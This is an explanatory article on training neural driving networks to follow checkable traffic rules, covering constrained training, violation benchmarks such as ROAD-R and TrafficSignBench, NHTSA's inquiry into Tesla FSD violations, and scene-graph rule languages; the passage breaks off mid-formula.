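# Training neural driving models to obey safety rules as well as match accurate driving data

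## What a driving network is trained to do, and where a safety rule can enter

A driving network is a neural network that turns sensor input, such as camera images, into steering and acceleration, a planned path, or labels that a controller uses. Developers usually train one on recorded driving by adjusting it until its outputs come close to what the recorded driver did. This procedure doesn't include traffic laws, so a network can match the recordings closely and still run a stop sign. Some researchers therefore write driving rules in a form that a computer can check and also train the network to follow them.

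Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues (2025) point out in *T4PC* that engineers mostly check a network against safety rules after training, so finding a violation means restarting an expensive process. Their framework, T4PC (Training for Property Conformance), moves these checks into training.

Older self-driving software had an obvious place for a traffic rule. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), the dominant design for more than two decades was a pipeline of separate modules for sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. An engineer who wanted the car to stop at red lights could write that into the planning code. But no team could write rules for every odd case on a city street. End-to-end networks, which developers train as one unit from sensor input to driving command, replace the hand-written code, so there is no longer an obvious place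 for the rule. Nebot and Berrio Perez put the turning point in 2024, when version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of C++ with a single network.

### One camera frame, from pixels to a correction

In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained an early driving network at NVIDIA to turn the pixels from one front-facing camera directly into a steering command. The human driver's steering angle was the only training signal.

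*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017) describes the layers of PilotNet, a network of this kind. A camera frame enters as a grid of numbers, which the first layer rescales in a fixed way. Five convolutional layers then slide small grids of weights across the image and respond to local patterns, such as edges and, in later layers, road features. Three fully connected layers combine these responses into one number, the inverse of the turning radius. This number is zero on a straight road. There is no hard boundary between the layers that find features and the layers that steer. Adding a rule to such a network is awkward because no designated point inside it represents whether the light is red.

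Toledo and colleagues trained a much larger network of this kind. It starts from ResNet34, a standard pretrained image network, and outputs steering and acceleration, both on a scale from −1 to 1. For acceleration, −1 is the strongest braking signal and 1 is the strongest signal to speed up. For steering, the scale covers −70 to 70 degrees.

Suppose a frame shows a red light, the recorded driver braked with an acceleration value of −0.30, and the network outputs −0.10 (the numbers are invented for illustration). The accuracy loss is the training error between the network's output and the recorded answer. If it is the squared difference, the acceleration part is (−0.10 + 0.30)² = 0.04. The slope of that loss with respect to the output is 2 × 0.20 = 0.40. The slope is positive, so a lower output, meaning harder braking, would reduce the loss.

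Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through the layers and finds the corresponding slope for every trainable weight. Then comes the gradient step:

new weight = old weight − η × slope

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of each step. A single step changes very little. Toledo and colleagues set η to 0.0001 and went through 1,351 batches of 256 frames fifteen times, for about 20,000 steps.

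### Commands, paths and labels

Driving networks differ in what they output, which affects how easily a developer can apply a rule to them. For example, TCP and Interfuser are open-source systems that both scored near the top of the leaderboard for the driving simulator CARLA. TCP takes one camera image, the car's speed and a target point on the route, and outputs steering and acceleration. Interfuser takes three camera images, a lidar scan (distances measured by laser), the speed and the target point. It outputs ten future positions for the car and labels such as the status of the traffic light, which hand-written code then turns into steering and acceleration.

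Other networks only output labels. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) describes a pedestrian detector that draws a box around each person in the image, which the planning software then uses. *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) describes a network that first estimates a few quantities a person can read, such as the distance to surrounding cars.

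All of these are cases of perception-based control, in which decisions depend on what a learned model infers from images or other rich sensor data. Basic cruise control is different because it uses a speed that the car measures directly, whereas no sensor on a camera-driven car directly measures whether the light for its lane is red.

A rule about braking is easiest to apply to TCP, because TCP outputs the acceleration directly. With Interfuser, controller code converts the planned path into braking, so a developer has to work out how changing the path would change the braking. Training a pure detector can improve its labels, but the braking depends on how the controller uses them.

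### Copying a driver, and testing the copy

Training on recorded driving, as in the example above, is imitation learning. Nebot and Berrio Perez say it produces smooth and natural driving in common situations but is weak in rare ones, where there are few recordings and human drivers themselves react inconsistently. In *SD4AS*, the doctoral dissertation that grew out of the same work, Toledo (2025) notes that a network may also learn to mimic unsafe behaviour in its dataset, since ordinary training objectives contain no penalty for breaking a rule.

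Fine-tuning is further training of a network that has already been trained. It takes less computation than training from scratch. Developers usually change the network's weights by smaller amounts at each step, to avoid damaging what it already does well. Toledo and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold for fine-tuning.

In reinforcement learning, the network drives, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward based on what happens. Training then makes actions that led to higher reward more likely.

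An open-loop test runs the network on recorded data, so its outputs do not affect what it receives next. If it brakes too late in one frame, the next frame still comes from the recorded drive. In a closed-loop test, the network drives the car, so braking too late leaves it closer to the junction and moving faster than it should be. Toledo and colleagues ran both kinds of test. They counted violations on recorded frames from a simulated town that they had left out of training, and they let fine-tuned versions of TCP and Interfuser drive ten routes in CARLA. They name the missing driving context as a limitation of the open-loop results. Their closed-loop results are also limited, because a simulator reproduces only some of what happens on a road.

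### A rule has two halves

A rule is a statement of the form "if the scene satisfies the precondition, the output must satisfy the postcondition". In symbols, with x for the input and N(x) for the network's output:

pre(x) ⇒ post(N(x))

The running example will be the rule that a car must brake if the light for its lane is red or yellow. Toledo and colleagues include it in a set of eight rules they drew from the Virginia driving code. They express it with the precondition that the light controlling the car's lane is red or yellow and the postcondition that the acceleration output is −0.25 or lower.

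The network violates a rule when the precondition holds and the postcondition does not. If the light is red, an output of 0.10 violates the rule, while an output of −0.40 satisfies it. If the light is green, the network cannot violate the rule, even by braking for no reason, so a developer who wants to prevent needless braking must add another rule.

In the earlier frame, the recorded driver braked at −0.30, and the network's output of −0.10 gave an accuracy loss of 0.04. That output breaks the rule. An output of −0.50 would obey it but have the same accuracy loss, because the squared error treats braking too hard and braking too little as equally bad. The problem is worse if the recorded driver sped up to beat a yellow light, because the accuracy loss then pulls the network towards the violation.

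The rule's precondition is much harder to check than its postcondition. The postcondition takes one comparison between two numbers, but checking the precondition requires working out, from a grid of pixels, the colour of the light that governs this lane. T4PC does this with a scene graph, which describes the scene as a set of objects, their attributes and the relations between them.

The example rule is also so crude that a network could obey it in every frame and still drive badly. It does not include the distance to the stop line, so it requires the same minimum braking at five metres as at fifty. It also treats a yellow light that appears just as the car reaches the junction the same as a red one.

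### Two training problems

Ordinary training and training with a limit on violations look like this side by side:

| | Ordinary training | Constrained training |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the weights θ that minimise | f(θ) = average of ℓ(N(x; θ), y) over D | f(θ) = average of ℓ(N(x; θ), y) over D |
| Subject to | no condition | gᵢ(θ) ≤ εᵢ for every rule i |

The left-hand problem is the standard one, and *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine Learning via Differentiable Logics* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2025) writes it in much the same way. The right-hand problem adapts the general form in *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which is about requirements in deep learning in general and isn't specific to driving.

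The symbols are as follows:

- θ stands for all the weights of the network, and N(x; θ) is the output that the network gives for input x when it has those weights.
- D is the training data, a collection of pairs (x, y), where y is the recorded or labelled answer for x.
- ℓ is the accuracy loss on one pair, and f is its average over the data.
- gᵢ is the average rule loss for rule i. A rule loss is a number that is zero when a rule is obeyed and grows with the size of the violation.
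- εᵢ is the constraint level, the amount of violation that the training problem states as the most it allows.

For the red-light rule, the simplest rule loss is the amount by which the acceleration output exceeds −0.25 when the light is red or yellow. The output of −0.10 then has a rule loss of 0.15.

Because gᵢ is an average, networks that behave very differently can satisfy the same small constraint level. Over 10,000 frames, a level of 0.001 allows a total violation of 10. A network could reach that total by accelerating fully at a red light in eight frames, with a violation of 1.25 in each, or by braking too weakly by 0.05 in 200 frames. Few people would consider those two networks equally safe. A level of zero removes this ambiguity on the training data, but training may not be able to reach it, particularly if the network cannot detect the traffic light in some frames.

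### Where a rule can enter

A developer can bring a rule in at several points, and can use more than one of them on the same car:

- In the data, by adding frames in which the precondition holds, or by correcting or ignoring recorded answers that break the rule.
- In the loss, by adding the rule loss to the accuracy loss, either with a fixed penalty (a weight chosen before training and never changed) or with a Lagrange multiplier (a weight that training adjusts according to how far the constraint is violated).
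- In closed-loop training, by lowering the reward when the network runs a red light, or by setting a limit on how often it may do so.
- In the output layer, by ending the network with a safety layer, a final computation that replaces an output by one that satisfies the stated constraints.
- In correction while driving, by running a separate program that checks the rule on live sensor data and overrides the command when a violation is imminent, as Toledo does in *SD4AS*.

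These methods differ in how strictly they treat the rule. A soft constraint penalizes violations, but enough accuracy can outweigh the penalty. A hard constraint rules out any solution that violates the limit, however accurate it is. Ramirez and colleagues object that fixed penalties turn hard requirements into soft ones without making the change explicit. The penalty's weight determines how much accuracy can make up for a violation, but leaves no stated limit against which to check the finished network. A developer can also relax the requirement by lowering the weight, which looks like routine tuning.

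Their point is a good one, but a "hard" constraint guarantees less than a passenger might assume. The limit in the constrained problem applies to an average over the training data, not to the output for each new camera frame, and Ramirez and colleagues accept that a constraint met in training may not hold on new data. A safety layer or a correction program acts on each output as the car drives, so it can enforce the red-light rule frame by frame, but it depends on the perception system to identify the colour of the light. If the perception system classifies a red light as green, the program evaluates the rule's precondition as false and passes the command to accelerate through unchanged.

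## Finding the rule violations that accuracy scores hide

To check whether a trained network obeys a rule, a developer collects the cases in which the rule's precondition holds and calculates the fraction that are violations. This fraction is the violation rate for that rule. An accuracy score is calculated over every frame in the test, including long stretches of road where the rule never applied, so a network can have both high accuracy and a high violation rate.

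### How a network can be 99% accurate and miss half the stop signs

Suppose a test drive lasts about 83 minutes and the developer keeps two frames per second, which makes 10,000 frames. The route has 20 stop signs, and the driver brakes for the last five seconds before each one. That makes 10 braking frames per sign, or 200 in total. The network brakes correctly at ten of the signs, drives straight through the other ten, and matches the driver in all the remaining frames.

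frame accuracy = (10,000 − 100) / 10,000 = 99%

violation rate at stop signs = 10 / 20 = 50%

A network that ignored all 20 signs would still be 98% accurate.

The accuracy loss is also an average over frames, so training has the same problem. Suppose the network's acceleration output is 0.5 too high in the 100 frames at the missed signs. The squared error in each is 0.25, which adds 0.0025 to the average for the whole drive. An error of only 0.05 in the other 9,900 frames, which a passenger would hardly notice, adds almost the same amount. Training can therefore lower the loss about as much by removing these small errors as by learning to stop at the ten signs.

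The squared error also depends only on the size of the gap between the output and the recorded answer. An output that is 0.3 too high adds the same error on an empty motorway as in front of a pedestrian. A developer could give the dangerous frames more weight, but would first need a way to identify them, which is most of the effort in writing a rule.

Railway crossings and active school zones are less common than stop signs, and a test drive may include neither. Its accuracy score then contains no information about how the model handles them. The training data has the same gaps. Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) argue in *TrafficSignBench* that learned planners (networks that choose the car's path) generalise poorly to these cases because recorded drives contain too few of them.

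Accuracy scores also count whatever the recorded driver did as correct. If the driver in the example rolled through four of the 20 stop signs, a network that copied the driver perfectly would be 100% accurate and break the rule at those four signs. A network that stopped at all 20 would score lower because it obeyed the rule where the driver didn't. Even Nebot and Berrio Perez, who favour end-to-end driving, accept that imitation tends to reproduce human biases.

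The last problem appears only when the network drives. Suppose it steers one degree too far left at 15 metres per second. After two seconds, the car has travelled 30 metres and drifted about half a metre sideways. An open-loop test would not reveal this drift, but in a closed-loop test the next frame shows the road from half a metre further left. The training data may contain few views like that, so the next steering output may be worse, and the errors compound.

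Developers can reduce this effect by teaching the network to recover. Smirnova and colleagues, for example, rendered each training frame a second time from a viewpoint shifted one metre sideways and turned five degrees. They kept the original path as the correct answer, so the network learned to steer back to it.

### ROAD-R: 243 requirements on what a network reports

In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) tested six video networks against a written list of requirements. They started from ROAD, a dataset of 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each. In every frame, boxes mark the road users and traffic lights, and each box has labels from a list of 41. The labels describe what is in the box (such as a bus or a pedestrian), what it is doing (such as braking or showing red) and where it is (such as the pavement or a junction).

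The researchers wrote 243 requirements on which labels can go together. Of these, 214 forbid two labels from appearing together, such as red and green on one traffic light. Others limit an action to whatever can perform it. For example, anything labelled as crossing must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. One requires every box to contain an agent (the dataset's word for a road user or traffic light), and another requires every agent except a traffic light to have a location.

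More than 90% of the networks' predictions broke at least one requirement. Each prediction is the complete set of labels for one box, so this figure is not the share of frames or individual labels that were wrong. A box with 40 correct decisions and one contradiction counts as a violation, as does a box where nearly every decision is wrong.

The result also depends on the threshold the user chooses. The networks give every label a score between 0 and 1, and a label counts only if its score is above the threshold. Suppose a box gets 0.90 for "traffic light", 0.60 for "red" and 0.55 for "green" (invented numbers). At a threshold of 0.5, the light is labeled both red and green, which breaks a requirement. Raising the threshold to 0.58 removes "green" and resolves the contradiction. At 0.95, the box has no labels left, which breaks the requirement that every box contain an agent.

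Giunchiglia and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. More than 90% of predictions violated at least one requirement even at 0.1, where the share was lowest, and 99% did at 0.9. Most predictions broke about two requirements. An empty set of labels breaks exactly two, so many of the failures at high thresholds are probably boxes the network left unlabelled. These are less alarming than a traffic light labelled both red and green, but all six networks made that error too.

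A better accuracy score didn't mean fewer violations. The RCGRU network scored 30.78 on the standard accuracy measure for this task, against 27.57 for C2D, yet RCGRU broke the requirements more often. In *Machine Learning with Requirements*, Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023) use these results to argue that high accuracy does not guarantee acceptable behaviour. In one of their examples, a network correctly labels a traffic light as red, then labels it as both red and green in the next frame.

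Their conclusion is reasonable, but ROAD-R is weaker evidence for it than it looks. None of the six networks scored above 31 out of 100 on the accuracy measure, so these were not accurate networks with a hidden flaw. The experiment supports the narrower claim that, among networks of this quality, the more accurate one may break more requirements.

The requirements are also about coherent labels, and none of them tells a car what to do. A network that labelled every red light as green, and only green, would satisfy the requirement on traffic light colours. The researchers deliberately left out statements such as "pedestrians should cross at crossings", because people don't always do so and a correct label would then count as a violation. They also dropped the requirement that nothing can move towards and away from the car at once, because some of the dataset's own labels broke it. (They went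 on to train networks on the requirements, which a later section covers.)

### From recorded drives to simulated ones

Finding out whether a car stops requires testing how it drives. For years, many benchmarks instead scored a planned path against a recorded one. Smirnova and colleagues name Argoverse 2 and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset as examples, both of which measure the distance between the planned positions and the human driver's. This distance doesn't indicate which side of a stop line the car is on. If the driver stopped exactly at the line, a plan that ends one metre before it has the same error as a plan that ends one metre past it.

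Toledo and colleagues counted rule violations on recorded frames by checking each output against the rule. Smirnova and colleagues' conclusion that open-loop benchmarks make violations unobservable by design is therefore too broad for recorded data, though it is true of distance scores. Checking recorded frames can detect a network that doesn't brake for a red light, but it can't establish whether the car would have stopped in time from the speed its own earlier outputs had produced.

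Later benchmarks moved closer to real driving. NavSim (2024) simulates the planned path, but other road users don't react to the car. Bench2Drive (2024) lets the network drive in the CARLA simulator and detects infractions. Smirnova and colleagues object that its results are mostly organised by driving skill and by route, so they don't show systematically which rules a network breaks. A closed-loop score is still an average and can hide a failure at one type of sign, just as frame accuracy can.

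### TrafficSignBench: one sign at a time

TrafficSignBench (2026) tests planners on 34 traffic signs, each with a program that detects violations while the car drives. The signs fall into 29 types of scenario in four groups (priority, speed, obstacles and routing). Smirnova and colleagues based them on the Russian traffic code and placed them on real road layouts from Moscow in the MetaDrive simulator. Of the 29,000 scenarios, 5,800 are for testing, and no map appears in both the training and test sets.

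The scenarios are designed so that a car is unlikely to obey the sign by accident. In the yielding scenarios, a line of cars sets off on the main road just as the tested car approaches. In the routing scenarios, the sign prohibits the shortest route to the destination.

The main score is the share of drives in which the planner both obeys the sign and reaches its destination. This stops a planner from getting credit for a car that never arrives at the junction. The researchers tested 17 planners:

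- Eight standard planners without explicit access to the rules. Five are versions of IDM, a hand-written formula for following the car ahead. PPO and CaRL learned by reinforcement learning, and PlanT-2 learned by imitation.
- Eight "experts", which are the same planners with hand-written constraints added, such as hard braking before a stop line.
- PlanT-2-FT, a version of PlanT-2 that the researchers fine-tuned on drives that obeyed the signs.

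The table gives results for four of them as percentages. The last five columns show the joint score for obeying the sign and arriving.

| Planner | Reached destination | Collided | All scenarios | Routing | Obstacles | Speed | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 73.7 | 21.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 10.2 | 2.0 |
| PlanT-2 | 56.1 | 43.3 | 5.9 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 29.8 | 5.8 |
| PlanT-2-FT | 74.8 | 12.0 | 72.3 | 58.4 | 90.8 | 96.2 | 57.2 |
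| CaRL expert | 81.3 | 13.0 | 80.0 | 68.5 | 87.9 | 95.2 | 80.6 |

CaRL and PlanT-2-FT reached their destinations almost equally often, but CaRL broke the rule in nearly all of its successful drives, or around 70% of all its drives. A developer who looked only at how often the models reached their destinations would think them about equally good.

Of the conventional scores, only the collision rate was a good guide to the joint score. Across the eight standard planners and PlanT-2-FT, the rank correlation between the two was −0.93 (−1 would mean that fewer collisions always went with a better joint score). The correlation was almost zero for the routing signs, which a car can disobey without hitting anything, for example by driving the wrong way down an empty one-way street.

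The eight standard planners scored between 2.9% and 9.0% overall. These scores are a poor guide to how often such planners would break the law in ordinary traffic, because the scenarios are deliberately designed to induce violations. The planners also had no explicit access to the rules, so their scores partly reflect missing information. For example, a planner cannot determine from the road layout alone that a sign prohibits a left turn.

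To test whether PlanT-2-FT had learned to use the signs, the researchers hid each sign's identity but left its post in place as an unidentified object. On 580 test drives, the model's joint score fell from 72.8% to 15.4%. This is good evidence that the gain didn't come just from more training.

PlanT-2-FT complied with the sign in 96.6% of drives over the full test, but results for individual signs show that it failed both by breaking rules and by driving badly while obeying them. For one mandatory-direction sign, it obeyed the sign in every drive but reached its destination in only 36.0%. It collided in 37.5% of these drives and left the road in 28.5%. At pedestrian crossings and roundabouts, it complied in only about 81% of drives. These two of the 29 sign types produced 36.4% of all its violations.

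That last figure needs some caution. In the 580 drives of the hidden-sign test, compliance was only 90.3% even with the signs visible, so the violation rate was nearly three times that of the full test. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and the researchers don't explain it. They may have counted unfinished drives differently.

TrafficSignBench also gives planners a structured description of the scene, including the signs, instead of camera images, so they can't misread a sign. A car that relies on cameras has to recognise the sign first, and could do worse.

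### Traffic violations by Tesla cars on public roads

Evidence about cars on public roads is harder to interpret. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry into Tesla cars that broke traffic laws while using Full Self-Driving (FSD). *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025), the record that opened the inquiry, covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In most reports, a car entered a junction on a red light or moved into an oncoming lane. In some of the red-light crashes, the car appears to have stopped completely and then driven on while the light was still red. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understood that Tesla had since taken action.

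The inquiry began as a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA examines whether there may be a safety defect, according to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. The next stage, an engineering analysis, means NHTSA has found enough to suggest the problem may be real and significant.

In December 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla a list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). By then NHTSA had received 62 complaints and identified 14 crash reports and four media reports. In January 2026, its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 February to answer ten of the questions. Tesla had searched its records for words that might describe a traffic violation and still had 8,313 results to review by hand. It told NHTSA that the search returned many unrelated items, so this figure is not a count of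 violations. Tesla also expected to ask for more time on three of the questions.

The January memo doesn't contain a finding, and it is unclear whether NHTSA has since closed or upgraded the inquiry. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its inquiry into how Tesla's FSD performs in reduced visibility to an engineering analysis, but FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026) describes the traffic-law inquiry as separate.

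More recent cases add detail but don't settle the question. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that a Model 3 with its driver assistance on ran a stop sign in New Jersey and killed an 82-year-old man. The report doesn't establish what caused the crash or whether the car was using FSD or Tesla's more basic system, Autopilot. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition about Tesla robotaxis allegedly speeding in active school zones. According to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*, the evidence consists of three videos and four incidents, with no crashes, and a decision is expected around 21 January 2027.

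These records contain repeated reports of a widely used system violating basic traffic rules, but they don't give a rate. NHTSA asked Tesla for the number of miles driven with FSD engaged, and without that number nobody can compare the 58 incidents with the record of human drivers. Some of the reports are unverified. FSD requires a driver to supervise it at all times and remain responsible for obeying the law, so an incident can involve a failure by the driver as well as by the software.

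The records contain even less about training. The inquiry covers all versions of FSD, including some that may predate the end-to-end network, and the opening record doesn't discuss how Tesla trained any of them. A car may run a red light because it misperceived the light, or because it perceived the light correctly and planned to go anyway. A braking rule addresses the second failure directly but can't help much with the first. Answers to NHTSA's questions could distinguish the two, because for each crash the agency asks what the system perceived, whether its perception was accurate and what it planned to do.

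### Could more data and larger models be enough?

Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that end-to-end networks improved because of scale. In their account, networks trained on millions of hours of driving learn to respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and unusual pedestrians without anyone programming those responses. A large fleet also helps developers find rare cases, because the car can record the situation whenever a human driver takes over, and developers can use the recording for further training. Reinforcement learning in simulation then covers events too dangerous or too rare to collect on the road.

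If this is right, writing rules by hand could be wasted effort. The list would never be complete, and a rule as crude as the red-light rule could teach the network a bad habit. A network trained on enough good driving might learn when to brake better than any engineer could specify.

The argument is plausible, and the gap between PlanT-2 and PlanT-2-FT partly supports it. Smirnova and colleagues fine-tuned the network without a rule loss, using ordinary losses on its path and speed, 29,462 example drives and a single graphics processor. Its joint score rose from 5.9% to 72.3%. Better data was enough to produce most of the improvement possible on this benchmark.

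But the data was better because of explicit rules. The example drives came from the expert planners, which had hand-written constraints, and a program threw out every drive that broke the sign's rule or failed to reach its destination. The researchers had moved the rules from the loss to the data. A company that only collected more ordinary driving would not get the same examples, and it would also record more drivers rolling through stop signs.

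Closed-loop training has a similar limitation. PPO and CaRL both learned by driving in simulation, and they had the two lowest joint scores of all 17 planners, at 3.2% and 2.9%. Smirnova and colleagues describe CaRL's reward as one for completing the route, so taking a prohibited shortcut didn't lower its reward in training. Nebot and Berrio Perez say that rewards should encourage legal driving, among other outcomes, but a developer can only reward it with a program that uses explicit rules to detect when the car has broken the law. Nebot and Berrio Perez also acknowledge that poor rewards and unrealistic simulators can limit how well the improvement carries over to real roads.

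None of this refutes the argument about scale. PlanT-2-FT has only 37.2 million weights, and TrafficSignBench doesn't test the effect of enlarging a network and its training data. Tesla has a very large fleet, but the reports about it can't establish whether violations per mile are falling. A fair test would train two large networks on the same data, one with explicit rules and one without, and compare how often they violate each rule. Both networks would need the same checker, so even a developer who expects scale to work better than explicit rules would have to write the rules down.

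## Writing driving rules that can be checked against camera data

Virginia law forbids drivers from following another vehicle more closely than is "reasonable and prudent". A program can't check this rule directly against a camera frame, because no pixel is labelled "vehicle" and the law doesn't give a distance. Toledo therefore converts each frame into a scene graph and replaces "reasonable and prudent" with chosen numbers.

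### From pixels to a scene graph

In a scene graph, each object is a node, which can have attributes such as colour or speed, and each relation is an edge that runs from one node to another. Two nodes are always present: the ego vehicle, which is the car that carries the camera, and the lane it is in. In symbols:

SG = (V, E, kind, rel, att)

V is the set of nodes and E the set of edges. The other three are functions: kind returns the type of a node, rel the name of the relation on an edge, and att the attributes of either. For a car waiting at a red light, the graph can be as small as three statements:

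- The ego vehicle is in the ego lane.
- The traffic light controls the traffic of the ego lane.
- The traffic light is red.

The second statement is the main reason to use a graph. An object detector draws a box around each traffic light, but at a large junction with, say, five lights in different colours, the boxes don't show which one applies to the car. Three-dimensional boxes add distance but not that relation. A written description of the scene might include the relation, but a program can't rely on it appearing every time or in the same words.

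The developer chooses the objects and relations from what the rules mention. The red-light rule needs lights, their colours, lanes, and the relation between a light and the lane it controls. A following-distance rule needs vehicles, lanes, the relation "in front of", and distances, which the graph stores as bands such as 7 to 10 metres.

### The red-light rule, step by step

Toledo queries the graph with a small language called Scene Graph Language (SGL). It can filter a set of objects by an attribute, follow a relation forwards or backwards, and combine or count the resulting sets. For the red-light rule, the program does the following:

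1. It takes all the nodes and keeps the traffic lights.
2. It keeps the lights that are red or yellow.
3. It follows "controls the traffic of" from those lights to their lanes.
4. It follows "is in" from the ego vehicle to its own lane.
5. It checks whether any lane appears in both results. If so, the precondition is true.

Suppose the light for a left-turn lane is red while the light for the ego lane is green. Step 3 returns the left-turn lane and step 4 returns the ego lane. No lane is in both results, so the rule doesn't apply.

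The postcondition sets an allowed interval for each output of the driving network. For this rule, acceleration must lie between −1 and −0.25, while steering can take any value from −1 to 1. The permitted outputs form a rectangle, and the rule loss depends on how far an output lies outside it. A rectangle can't express a rule that allows two separate regions, such as "swerve left or right, but don't go straight", and Toledo and colleagues leave such rules to future work.

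### Choosing a following distance

T4PC's following-distance rule requires an acceleration of −0.25 or lower if an object is within 10 metres, in front of the car and in the same lane. The program finds the objects that meet each condition, then checks whether any object meets all three. Without the lane condition, a car parked at the kerb could trigger the rule.

The researchers chose the 10-metre distance. At 15 metres per second, a car covers it in two-thirds of a second, which is dangerously short. At 2 metres per second, it takes five seconds, so the rule requires braking in a slow queue where a human driver would keep rolling.

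Toledo turned the same section of the law into a different rule for a program that monitors a car as it drives. The car must not be within 4 metres of something in its lane while travelling faster than a set speed. He tried limits of 5, 10 and 15 metres per second. The 4 metres came from earlier scene-graph software, which labels that distance "near collision". Three driving systems (TCP, Interfuser and LAV) each drove ten routes in the CARLA simulator, and none broke the rule at any of the three speeds. This is weak evidence that they kept a prudent distance, because a car could follow five metres behind another on a fast road without breaking the rule.

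A badly chosen number can also make reasonable driving count as a violation. Another of Toledo's rules forbids stopping without a reason, where the accepted reasons are a red light, a stop sign or something within 7 metres in the same lane. The monitor reported violations in 17 of the 30 drives. Toledo inspected them and found that nine of the stops were unjustifiable. The other eight were reported because of faults in the rule. In four of these, the car had stopped for a stationary vehicle slightly more than 7 metres ahead, and in the other four a traffic light was just changing from red.

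### Three languages for rules

Propositional logic uses "and", "or", "not" and "if" to combine statements that are either true or false. It is enough for requirements such as ROAD-R's ban on labelling one traffic light both red and green, because every bounding box has the same fixed list of labels. It becomes clumsy when the number of objects varies. At a junction with six lights and four lanes, a developer would need 24 separate statements such as "light 1 controls lane 1".

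First-order logic adds variables that can stand for any object, so a single formula covers every junction:

∃x ∃y: Light(x) ∧ (Red(x) ∨ Yellow(x)) ∧ Controls(x, y) ∧ In(ego, y)

This means that a red or yellow light x controls a lane y that the ego vehicle is in. The SGL query above computes the same thing.

Temporal logic adds operators that describe the order of events. The main ones are G (always), F (eventually), X (in the next frame) and U (until). Toledo uses a version for sequences that end, as every drive does.

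| Language | A rule it can express | A rule it can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | One light can't be both red and green | Brake for whichever light controls this lane, at any junction |
| First-order logic over one scene graph | Brake if a red light controls this lane | Stop once, then pass the stop sign |
| Temporal logic over scene-graph queries | Stop before passing the stop sign | Yield to the particular car that arrived first |

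The last limitation comes from how Toledo combines the languages. The program queries each frame's graph, reduces the answer to true or false, and passes only that answer to the temporal formula, so the identity of the objects is lost. Suppose a rule forbids staying too close to the same vehicle for two consecutive frames. If the ego vehicle is close to one car, changes lanes, and is then close to a different car, the program reports a violation even though the ego vehicle followed neither car for long.

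### Stop, then proceed

Toledo's temporal rule for stop signs is

G((¬s ∧ X s) → X(s U (h ∨ G s)))

where s means that a stop sign controls the car's lane and h means that the car has halted. Whenever a stop sign begins to control the lane, it must go on doing so until the car halts, or until the recording ends with the sign still ahead. If the sign stops applying before the car has halted, the car has driven past it, and that is a violation. Software converts the formula into a machine with a few states, which keeps track of whether the car has halted yet. The rule is still looser than the law. It doesn't check that the car halted at the line, and it doesn't require a separate stop for each of two successive signs.

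T4PC can't train on this rule because it calculates the rule loss separately for each frame. When a car is three metres from the line, the camera image can be almost identical whether the car is rolling to a halt or about to set off again, but it should brake in the first case and accelerate in the second. A rule that depends only on the image has to require the same output in both cases. The violation is also certain only once the car passes the sign, so it doesn't show which of the earlier outputs to correct.

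Toledo and colleagues approximate the stop sign with two single-frame rules that use the car's speed:

- If the car is moving at 0.1 metres per second or more and a stop sign applies within 10 metres, acceleration must be −1, the strongest braking signal.
- If the car is slower than that, a stop sign applies within 10 metres, and nothing is within 7 metres ahead in the lane, acceleration must be at least 0.75.

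The rules use speed in place of the missing memory, since a car that has nearly stopped near a sign has probably just obeyed it. But once the car exceeds 0.1 metres per second, the first rule applies again and requires full braking. A car that obeyed both rules exactly would move towards the line in a series of tiny starts and stops. A trained network will probably drive more smoothly, because it also learns to match recorded drivers who pulled away normally. Both rules need a network that receives the car's speed. TCP does, but the simpler network that the researchers built from ResNet34 doesn't, so they left both rules out of its training.

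### How much of Virginia's driving code fits

Toledo estimates that scene-graph queries combined with temporal logic can express 76% of the applicable rules in Virginia's driving code. Of 207 numbered sections, it excluded 93 that are administrative or don't apply to typical self-driving systems, such as a ban on driving for more than 13 hours in any 24. Of the remaining 114, it classed 87 (76%) as fully expressible, eight as partly expressible and 19 as inexpressible. Four of the 19 are too vague, including the section on reckless driving. The other 15, such as right-of-way rules, require a program to track particular road users over time.

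The sections on red lights and stop signs are among the eight that are only partly expressible, and the section on following distance is among the 19 that aren't expressible at all. The rules described above are simplified substitutes for those sections. Toledo gives nine sample rules from six sections, only two of which are fully expressible according to the count. T4PC's eight training rules come from the same six sections.

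The count also gives a section about a minor manoeuvre the same weight as one that prevents fatal crashes. It includes temporal rules, which T4PC can't use, so the share of the code available for training must be lower than 76%, though Toledo doesn't estimate by how much.

### Checking that the data contains the rule's cases

A network can't learn a rule from data in which the precondition almost never holds. Before training, T4PC calculates the share of frames that satisfy each precondition and compares it with a threshold δ that the developer chooses. If the share is too low, the number of frames to add is

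t = ⌈(δ|D| − |Dᵢ|) / (1 − δ)⌉

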